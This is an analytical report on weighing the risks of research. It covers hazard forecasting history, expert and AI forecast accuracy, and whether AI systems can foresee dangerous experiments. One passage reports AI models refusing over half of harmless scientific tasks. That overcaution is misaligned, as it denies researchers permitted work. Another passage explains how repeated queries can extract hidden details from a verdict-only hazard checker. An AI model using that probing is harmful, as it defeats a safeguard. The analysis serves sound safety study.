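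Koh and Sanguanmoo also address the problem that developers usually know more than regulators and may not bear all the harm. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), points out that developers who disagree with the regulator have little reason to report their beliefs honestly. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a technology can expand in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. Below the cap, developers pay no penalty and choose their own pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives the regulator a better worst-case result across the ways developers might learn or profit. Among policies that match this result, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon later.

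A research funder could copy this by limiting how far a project may go before the next gate, whatever progress the scientists report. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. If all the danger lies in the first step, the only safe option is not to take it.

### A catastrophe that may already be under way

People can cross some thresholds without seeing any immediate sign of it. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the temperature at which it is bound to melt. In many earlier models, crossing the threshold caused the catastrophe immediately, so a planner who saw no catastrophe could be certain that everything tried so far was safe. In other models, the catastrophe was certain to happen eventually. Liski and Salanié allow for a delay of unknown length,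 and keep track of the *legacy of the past*, the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe.

For example, suppose that a step has a 5% chance of triggering a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe on its way has a 50% chance of appearing in each year. After one quiet year, the legacy is:

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

After three quiet years, the risk is about 0.7%. It falls only while people take no new steps, so a laboratory that takes a new step every month cannot treat a quiet year as proof that its latest work was safe. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, call this reassurance "pseudo-learning" because it comes only from having survived so far.

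Liski and Salanié find that a large legacy can justify taking either more risk or less. If restraint would do little to soften the catastrophe, the planner should take more risks, to enjoy the benefits while they last. But if it would reduce the damage, the planner should pull back at once and may resume later, when enough time has passed without a disaster. In a pandemic, this could mean an early lockdown followed by a gradual reopening.

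Even after a dangerous idea is out, the case for pulling back is usually stronger than the case for continuing, because further work can fill in steps that an attacker lacks and defenders can use the extra time. The research equivalent of the fatalistic policy, the claim that further work can do no harm at that point, is therefore rarely true.

### When the loss is extinction

The worked example puts the loss at 1,000, ten times the later benefit, but there is no agreed figure for the loss from human extinction. If analysts treat the loss as infinite, every action with any chance of causing it has an expected value of minus infinity, so a risk of one in a trillion looks as bad as a risk of one in two. Refusing to do the research may also leave people slightly more exposed to another extinction risk. Both choices then have an expected value of minus infinity, and analysts cannot rank them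 by expected value.

It is often possible to do without the figure. If L is the loss, going ahead now is worth:

10 + 95 − 0.05 × L

Waiting for information that will arrive by itself is worth 95 regardless of the size of the loss, L, so it is the better choice whenever L is above 200. People who put L at 1,000, a million or infinity can therefore all agree to wait.

People who estimate the loss, L, differently agree on less when exploring is the only way to learn whether the direction is harmful. Going ahead is then better than giving up only if L is below 2,100, so someone who puts the loss at 1,000 would proceed and someone who puts it at 10,000 would not. The larger the loss, the safer a study must be to be worth doing. If L is a million, a study that would settle the question is worth doing only if it has less than about a 0.2% chance of causing the loss when the direction is harmful.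 If L is 1,000, the same study is worth doing even at 20%.

Another approach asks how much the benefits could ever be worth. Acemoglu and Lensman simply subtract damages from output, and note that this may not suit extinction. They cite Charles Jones, who found that the decision to use a dangerous but productive technology depends heavily on people's aversion to risk and on whether there is an upper limit to how much good extra consumption can do. Imagine that present life is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and no amount of wealth could raise the value of life above 120. The largest chance of extinction worth accepting for unlimited wealth is then *p*, where:

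120 × (1 − p) = 100, so p ≈ 17%

With an upper limit of 101, the acceptable risk is about 1%. If there is no upper limit, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. These calculations count only people now alive, and including future generations would lower the acceptable risk.

The probability of a loss is usually as uncertain as its size. The OECD chapter argues that waiting can still help when nobody knows the probabilities, as long as the delay may reveal something about them. For mirror bacteria, tests on non-living molecules could provide that information, and scientists can agree to run them first without agreeing on how likely or how large the loss would be.

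## How well have technological hazards been predicted?

The calculations about waiting all depend on an estimate of how likely the harm is. One way to judge how far to trust such estimates is to check how past ones turned out. A physicist foresaw nuclear weapons almost 12 years before anyone exploded one, but the sedative thalidomide had already harmed many unborn children before anyone recognized the danger.

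### Four well-known cases

In September 1933, Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard soon realised that if one neutron could split an atom and release two more, the reaction would spread by itself. He applied for a patent in 1934. He later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he saw that the reaction could drive a bomb. He did not know which element would work, and was still searching when chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that uranium splits. Szilard then asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject, but a French group published anyway. His prediction was correct and very early, but it did not prevent the bomb. His fear that Germany would build one helped persuade the United States to start its own programme.

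Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators. Two years later one of them, Thomas Midgley, inhaled some at a scientific meeting and blew out a candle with it to show that the gas was neither toxic nor flammable. He was right, but CFCs react with so little that they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from that light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a much larger loss than anyone had predicted, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production.

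Midgley had also discovered, in 1921, that adding a lead compound to petrol makes engines run more smoothly. Lead was a well-known poison, and a chemist in the US Public Health Service warned about the additive in 1922, before it went on sale. After several workers who made it died in 1924, the companies suspended sales and the government appointed a committee. The committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months and found no good reason for a ban. It cautioned that slow poisoning might show up only after years and asked for further studies, but the government left most of that research to the industry. The United States started to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Collingridge may have been right that nobody could foresee the trouble in 1908, but officials had a specific warning by 1925.

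The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 and promoted it as unusually safe. Many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the company withdrew it. The drug harmed around 10,000 children. The company had not properly tested it in pregnancy, but ordinary tests on rats or mice might have missed the danger because they are much less sensitive to this effect than people.

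| Technology | In use from | Warning | Timing of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1933–34 | More than ten years before |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | Shortly before |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | Four years after |
| CFCs | Early 1930s | 1974 | More than 40 years after |

The danger of CFCs was missed in 1930 but correctly predicted in 1974. Midgley checked CFCs for the dangers he knew about and missed a reaction that happens in the stratosphere, as Castle Bravo's designers missed one in the bomb's fuel. The early warning about lead was possible because people already knew that lead was poisonous and only had to ask how much of it the public would breathe in.

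The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug because the American company that wanted to sell it had not shown that it was safe. She did not foresee the birth defects at first, although in 1961, after reports of nerve damage in adults, she asked for evidence about the drug's use in pregnancy. She could block the drug without predicting the harm because the company had to produce evidence of safety.

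### How common are false alarms?

Warnings are much less useful if most of them are wrong. The most thorough attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles critical of regulation.

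To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 qualified:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
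| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in preserved meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Few cases qualified, even though the people who proposed them were looking for false alarms. More than a quarter of the proposed cases were real dangers.

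But the figure of four depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The 32 uncertain cases matter even more. Counting only real risks and confirmed false alarms, 4 out of 32 cases were false alarms, or about 13%. If every uncertain case also turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also favour precaution, and their list omits some cases, such as the early rules on recombinant DNA, which NIH relaxed when the feared infections did not appear.

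The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do harm. In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected a group of soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, and scientists believed that a new strain always led to a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated because of a rare nerve disease. The disease struck about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

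Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew. One adviser had suggested a more cautious option, making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed this. Some officials feared that distribution would then take too long. Two later studies, one on six volunteers and one on monkeys, suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. The harm came from acting on a mistaken prediction in a way that nobody could reverse.

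### Forecasts of new technology

Researchers have also scored large collections of forecasts, which avoids relying on a few famous cases. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 specific forecasts from five 1990s descriptions of the equipment armies would have by 2020. They asked ten senior US Army scientists how far each had come true. A forecast counted as correct if a complete system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use in any technologically developed country.

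The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Forecasts about computing and communications also did better in an older set. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002), a panel judged 100 innovations that two futurists had predicted in 1967. The panel rated fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications.

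Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found much lower accuracy with a stricter test. The predicted date could be off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a technology predicted in 2000 to arrive in 2020 had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. According to Kott and Perconti, 38% to 39% of the forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those that looked further.

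Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti checked whether a technology existed by a certain year, while Fye and colleagues also penalised forecasters when it arrived earlier than predicted. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best for predicting when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. RAND's estimate that scientists might create mirror life in ten to 30 years is therefore probably a rough guide at best.

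In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can learn much from studies of past long-range forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 gave a date range of 1972 to 1988 for "reliable weather forecasts" without defining "reliable". Few forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether somebody who was right half the time was overconfident. We also usually can't tell how hard the questions were, because nobody recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary member of the public would have predicted. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study from Bryce Space and Technology, which extracted 769 long-range forecasts from 17 documents, but he found its results difficult to learn from too.

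These studies provide even less evidence about hazards, because they mostly tested predictions that a technology would exist and rarely predictions that it would do harm. Someone who correctly predicted in 1930 that every home would have a refrigerator could still have failed to predict the damage that refrigerants would do to the ozone layer. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, though they consider such a failure to predict as serious as a wrong forecast, since a country may face an enemy with a weapon it never expected. A research panel has the same problem when nobody mentions a danger.

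### Forecasts about AI

Some recent forecasts about AI stated probabilities, so researchers can score them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. Others were *superforecasters*, people who had predicted the answers to earlier short-range questions very accurately. The median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%.

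The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, while specialists gave 24.6%. But both groups expected too much from climate technology, predicting that machines would remove at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they did.

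Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, but it is useless for assessing hazards because it never predicts a disaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to ask several people.

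The people who did best on the 38 short-range questions were no more or less worried about 2100 than the others. The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but the results don't help anyone choose between the 20% and 9% forecasts.

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most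 people, but had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some people did expect too much. *AI 2027* described a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with events and estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario was still more accurate than most forecasts. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth yet. Most of Todd's examples depend on the same trend in AI, so somebody who misjudged the trend once would have got many of them wrong. They are therefore weaker evidence about forecasters in general than the same number of independent examples would be.

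Forecasts of harm from AI are harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' figures therefore implied a risk five times their main estimate.

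A later experiment pointed the other way. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict a trial in which 153 beginners attempted basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Some of the beginners could use the AI models of mid-2025 and others only the internet:

| Share of beginners completing the three main tasks | With AI | Internet only |
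|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference between the two groups of beginners was small enough to be due to chance. Virologists, who know the work best, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

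So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in practice. Better models may have changed the second result since 2025. But when experts have underestimated an ability, an assessor can't assume they also underestimated the danger, because the danger depends partly on what people manage to do with that ability.

### Why the record is hard to score

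When people act on a warning, they may prevent the harm that would have proved it right. Vanston, the chairman of a forecasting company, writes that this is why the best forecasts often don't come true. Most of the ozone loss that scientists feared in the 1980s never happened, because governments cut CFC production. Somebody who looked only at the outcome could mistake the warning for a false alarm. It is easier to tell a false alarm from a prevented harm when some people did not act on the warning. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976–77, so the American vaccine cannot explain why the epidemic failed to appear.

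The cases that people remember are also a poor sample. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and ten are right. If historians remember nine of those ten but only nine of the 90 wrong ones, half of the warnings in their books will be correct, although the true share is 10%. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) says its first volume examined selected past hazards and asked whether people could have acted sooner. According to Hansen and Tickner, every case in that volume was a real danger that people had failed to act on. Such a collection can show that people ignored good warnings, but it can't be used to estimate the share of warnings that are correct.

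For the worst dangers there is almost nothing to count. Suppose one expert thinks the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%, and we consider them equally likely to be right. Ten years without an epidemic would hardly change our minds:

0.985¹⁰ / (0.985¹⁰ + 0.997¹⁰) ≈ 0.47

The chance that the more worried expert is right has fallen only from 50% to 47%. After a century without an epidemic, that chance would still be about 23%, and by then the technology would have changed so much that the original estimates would no longer apply.

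### Is foresight good enough to guide research?

A sceptic can argue from this record that nobody should restrict research based on a prediction. Midgley's colleagues could not have foreseen the ozone hole, most specialists misjudged how AI would develop over just a few years, and forecasts of when a technology will arrive are usually wrong when they look more than ten years ahead. On this view, a panel with no better foresight would stop useful work and let dangerous work through.

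Supporters of precaution draw the opposite lesson, that people ignored good warnings. Leaded petrol is their best example. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers, but their evidence cannot establish this because nobody has counted the neglected dangers or the forgotten warnings in a comparable way.

People have often predicted hazards correctly when they could explain how the harm would come about, using physics, chemistry or medicine that others could check. Some still got the details or the date wrong. Szilard, Molina and Rowland, and the critics of leaded petrol could all give such an explanation. When nobody has identified a way for the harm to happen, as with CFCs in 1930, a panel has no prediction to act on. A reviewer can still require general safety tests, as Kelsey did, but that works best for products such as drugs, where people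 know roughly what to test.

A warning can justify a short pause even if it is probably wrong. In the worked example about waiting, a harmful direction caused a loss of 1,000. If pausing to investigate loses 10 and would reveal the truth, it is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right. Giving up the research permanently, and with it a later benefit of 100, makes sense only above about 9%. Even if all of Hansen and Tickner's uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, 28 of the 64 alarms (44%) would have been real. But those alarms were prominent enough for critics to dispute, and a panel may hear many weaker ones. If a panel paused research for every speculative worry and only one in 1,000 was right, it would lose 10,000 through pauses to prevent a loss of 1,000. It should therefore ask whoever raises the alarm to explain how the harm would happen, and give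 other specialists a chance to find mistakes in the explanation.

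## Can AI forecast which research will prove dangerous?

In 1930 nobody warned about CFCs because nobody had connected refrigerants with the upper atmosphere. An AI system trained on most of the scientific literature might make such connections sooner, and a funder might then learn that an experiment is dangerous before anyone runs it. Whether a system can do this is hard to test, because the test requires a danger that specialists take seriously but the system has never encountered.

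### Foreseeing mirror life

In late 2024, Kevin Esvelt knew of a danger of this kind as a co-author of the forthcoming technical report on mirror bacteria. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes an experiment he ran before the report came out. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, an hour to predict what would happen if somebody released a mirror version of *E. coli*. Ten could use web search and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a leading language model at the time, and the other two had only web search.

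Esvelt also questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, himself, trying not to give away anything that would earn marks. Sonnet then graded all the answers out of 100, using a marking scheme based on the technical report. For comparison, it graded a magazine article from 2010 about mirror bacteria:

| Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet | 28 on average |
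| Two biologists with web search only | 43 on average |
| The 2010 article | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The model gave the biologists no measurable help. It often misled them with the claim that mirror bacteria would starve, which most of them accepted. Esvelt repeatedly asked the model for examples and told it to reconsider, whether or not its answer was right. This failed with Haiku, whose summary still described mirror bacteria as unable to survive anywhere.

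Esvelt suggests that models pass through four stages. At first they cannot explain a new danger to anyone. Then they can explain it only to an expert who already knows about it, later to an expert who doesn't, and finally to an untrained person. He sees the second stage as an early warning for developers, though he notes that a new model might skip it. A model at the second stage is nearly useless to a funder who wants to learn about unknown dangers, because it can explain a danger only to someone who already knows about it.

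The experiment was very small, and two people are far too few for a comparison group. An informed questioner can also give hints without meaning to, for example by moving on only when the answer is right. The marking scheme deducted points for saying that mirror bacteria would quickly die off or would not infect people, so the ecologists who have since argued that ordinary microbes would outcompete mirror bacteria would have lost marks. Sonnet's score of 80 therefore measures agreement with a disputed report.

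Esvelt also didn't ask about an organism that experts agree is harmless. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether persistent questioning helped Sonnet recognise a real danger or would have led it to judge any organism dangerous.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models. Esvelt mentions a smaller pilot by an AI developer in which another leading model also failed to help people who did not know the answer. A simple repeat would now prove little, because recent models have probably been trained on the report.

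The closest recent evidence comes from Anthropic's biological safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Specialists found that the model rarely produced new ideas and was too optimistic until somebody challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, much as in Esvelt's experiment with a far weaker model. In a defensive exercise, general biologists used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of plant disease specialists. But the specialists noticed a conflict between some of the proposed defences that the model had not pointed out, and hazard assessment depends on noticing such problems.

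### Predicting the results of experiments

If an AI system could predict an experiment's result, a panel could sometimes do without the experiment. Early tests were encouraging. In BrainBench, published in 2024, language models picked the real summary of a neuroscience study over one with altered results 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two ideas in AI research would work better. On one set of questions, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts.

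Those tests offered only two answers to choose from. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with 100 tasks from recent papers and 16 from unpublished laboratory experiments. In each task, an AI agent had up to eight hours to rank a set of experiments by their results, such as how much of a chemical each reaction would produce. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. If the true order of five experiments is A, B, C, D, E and the agent predicts B, D, A, C, E, it has put seven of the ten pairs in the right order and scores 0.5.

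Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the published experiments, 0.478, but completed only 44 of the 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed them all and averaged 0.431. Even the best systems clearly beat chance on only about half the tasks. These results probably understate how well the systems would do on ordinary experiments, because Tu and colleagues left out easy trends and chose many tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by Astra's scores in a pilot.

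The ability was uneven in the unpublished experiments. Every system was nearly perfect at ranking battery liquids by electrical conductivity, with scores between 0.89 and 0.95. The scores for ranking such liquids by the range of voltages they can withstand ran from −0.55 to 0.07, no better than guessing. Success at predicting one property of a substance is therefore weak evidence of success at predicting another, and a hazard with no precedent usually involves a property that nobody has measured.

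More computing did not help either. Astra scored no better at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, though it typically took 4.8 times as long. Tu and colleagues think the systems' weakness is scientific judgement, because the systems often calculated something that was convenient but did not determine the result.

In one test in *TasteVal* (2026), models predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments after seeing the results of earlier experiments in the same series. *TasteVal* also reports that the results of 24 experiments, each re-run nine times, varied by chance, so even a perfect forecaster would make some errors. This kind of prediction suits a long series of similar experiments, but it is much less useful for the first experiment in a new direction, which has no earlier results to learn from.

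### Calculations and tournaments

AI systems are far better at physics calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially marked several more answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' solutions.

This could make theoretical safety arguments more reliable. In the earlier example, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument raised the risk of disaster from one in a billion to about one in ten million. If an AI check caught nine out of ten flaws, the overall risk would fall to about one in 90 million:

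10⁻⁹ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

But the check would have to catch omissions as well as mistakes in calculation. Repeating the Castle Bravo calculation perfectly would not have revealed the missing lithium-7 reaction. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" work, in which someone has already chosen the question and the method. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing questions and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard.

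That may be changing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, though somebody had already posed them.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, which tests judgement about future events. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, where the score is roughly the average squared error and lower is better. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

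Even a model that won such a tournament might be no good at judging catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic next year at 0.3%, another puts it at 1.5%, and none happens. Their squared errors are:

0.003² = 0.000009 and 0.015² = 0.000225

The gap is about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of the gap between the superforecasters and the model. One forecaster may be overestimating the risk fivefold, but this barely affects the score.

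| Ability | Evidence so far | Use for a hazard with no precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting experiments | Better than chance, but uneven | Limited, unless similar experiments exist |
| Physics calculation | Nearly perfect on well-defined problems | High, once somebody has named the hazard |
| Forecasting tournaments | Close to the best humans in 2025 | Low |
| Thinking of new dangers | Weak without an informed user | Would be the highest |

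AI can already help a great deal with checking whether a suspected danger is real, at least in physics. There is little evidence that it can identify a possible danger in the first place.

### Systems designed to estimate harm

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for speeding up the development of AI applications that help people anticipate and plan for new dangers. It proposes which tools to prioritise but does not show that any of them can recognise a new hazard.

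*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before another system acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the estimate was too high. A funder could use the same kind of check on research proposals.

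The estimate depends on which explanations of the world the guardrail takes seriously. Suppose it considers three theories about an experiment:

| Theory | Chance that it is right | Chance of harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is about 3% when each theory is weighted by how likely it is. A very cautious guardrail would use the theory that predicts the most harm, which gives 50%. If it ignored theories with less than a 10% chance of being right, the highest estimate left would be 2%, which is lower than the average.

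*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested rules of this kind in a simple simulated game. When a rule used only the most probable theories, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that in fact caused harm half the time. A rule that uses many theories blocks more harmless actions. New hazards make it harder to choose how many theories to use, because the theory that predicts the harm will often look unlikely at first, as it did with mirror life.

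Bengio and colleagues point out another difficulty, with questions about events that seem almost impossible. If X is the event, the guardrail has to calculate:

P(harm given X) = P(harm and X) / P(X)

The probability of harm given X is undefined if P(X) is zero. If P(X) is one in a billion and the chance of both X and harm is one in 100 billion, the probability of harm given X is 1%. But an error of one in ten billion in the second figure could raise the result to 11%. The proposed remedy is to reject questions about extremely unlikely events, especially if harm could result. That is prudent for a guardrail, but people who ask about unprecedented research may get no answer when they most need one.

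*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a newer design that also accounts for the harm a prediction itself could do. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harmful event by too large a factor, compared with giving no prediction. This addresses information hazards directly, but the designer has to specify the harmful event in advance. For example, a guardrail designed to prevent epidemics would not block predictions about a chemical that destroys the ozone layer.

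Measuring the change in odds can also block a small increase in risk while allowing a larger one. A prediction that raises the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the odds, while one that raises it from 10% to 11% increases them by only 11%. With a limit of 50%, the guardrail would withhold the first and release the second, although the second adds ten times as much risk.

### Hazard checks already in use

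AI companies already run automatic checks on scientific questions, and these have blocked a lot of harmless work. In tests by Tu and colleagues, Opus 5.5 refused 56 of 100 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69, almost always because a separate program had flagged a biological risk. Both refused every medical task. GPT-6 Astra refused none. All the tasks came from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, so it is unlikely that more than half were dangerous.

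Companies are trying to reduce these false alarms. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut such blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Verified organisations can apply to use Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

These checks mainly detect subjects that people already consider dangerous. That is useful against known weapons, but the mousepox researchers were working on a contraceptive for mice. A check for dangerous subjects might have stopped their project simply because it involved a virus, along with thousands of harmless projects. To stop only the dangerous one, the check would have had to predict the result.

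### Does the original problem return?

An AI system that works out how a harm could happen then has that knowledge, and anyone who can read its output may have it too. How serious this is depends on the question. A system that checks whether a bomb could ignite the air produces nothing an attacker could use. A system that finds a weakness in a cipher normally does so by finding an attack, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mirror life is in between, because an explanation of why mirror bacteria might evade the immune system doesn't tell anyone how to build them.

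The ability to predict results is itself useful to attackers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which studies how well models judge biological hypotheses, acknowledges that this skill could inform harmful research. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) similarly warns about predicting AI experiments, which could speed up work on more powerful AI as easily as work on safety.

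One response is to let the system read a proposal in private and return only a verdict, such as "go ahead" or "stop". This protects the details if people ask once, but repeated questions can reveal them. Suppose a programme has 1,000 possible experiments and exactly one is dangerous. Somebody could submit half of them as a single proposal, see whether the verdict is "stop", and then divide the dangerous half again. Ten answers are enough to find the experiment, because:

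2¹⁰ = 1,024

Adding random errors to the verdicts gives little protection. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a person who asks the same question nine times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. A better defense is to limit how many proposals each institution can submit and to give the same answer whenever a proposal comes back with small changes. Even then, several institutions could pool their answers, and people can learn where to look from a single "stop".

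A bare verdict is also hard to check. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 proposals, it would flag 95 that are dangerous and 4,995 that are not:

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

More than 98% of the "stop" verdicts would be wrong, and nobody could tell which ones without seeing the reasons. Reviewers usually judge a warning by asking how the harm would happen, and a system that gives only verdicts hides that information. Zero-knowledge proofs can't solve this problem in biology, because no computer program can confirm that a virus would spread between people.

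Verdicts can also depend on how somebody asks. In an example from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), the model GPT-6-Sol answered "Yes—substantially" when a user asked whether anyone had already studied a privacy question. In a separate judgement from the same evidence, it answered no and put the chance of an earlier study at 30%. Readers can notice such a contradiction only if they see the evidence as well as the verdict.

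The better design uses the system to sort proposals. It would pass most without comment and send its reasons for flagging the rest to a small group of cleared specialists, who in this example would read about 5,000 explanations instead of 100,000 proposals. The drawback is that a few more people would learn dangerous details.

### Restricting access and deleting the working

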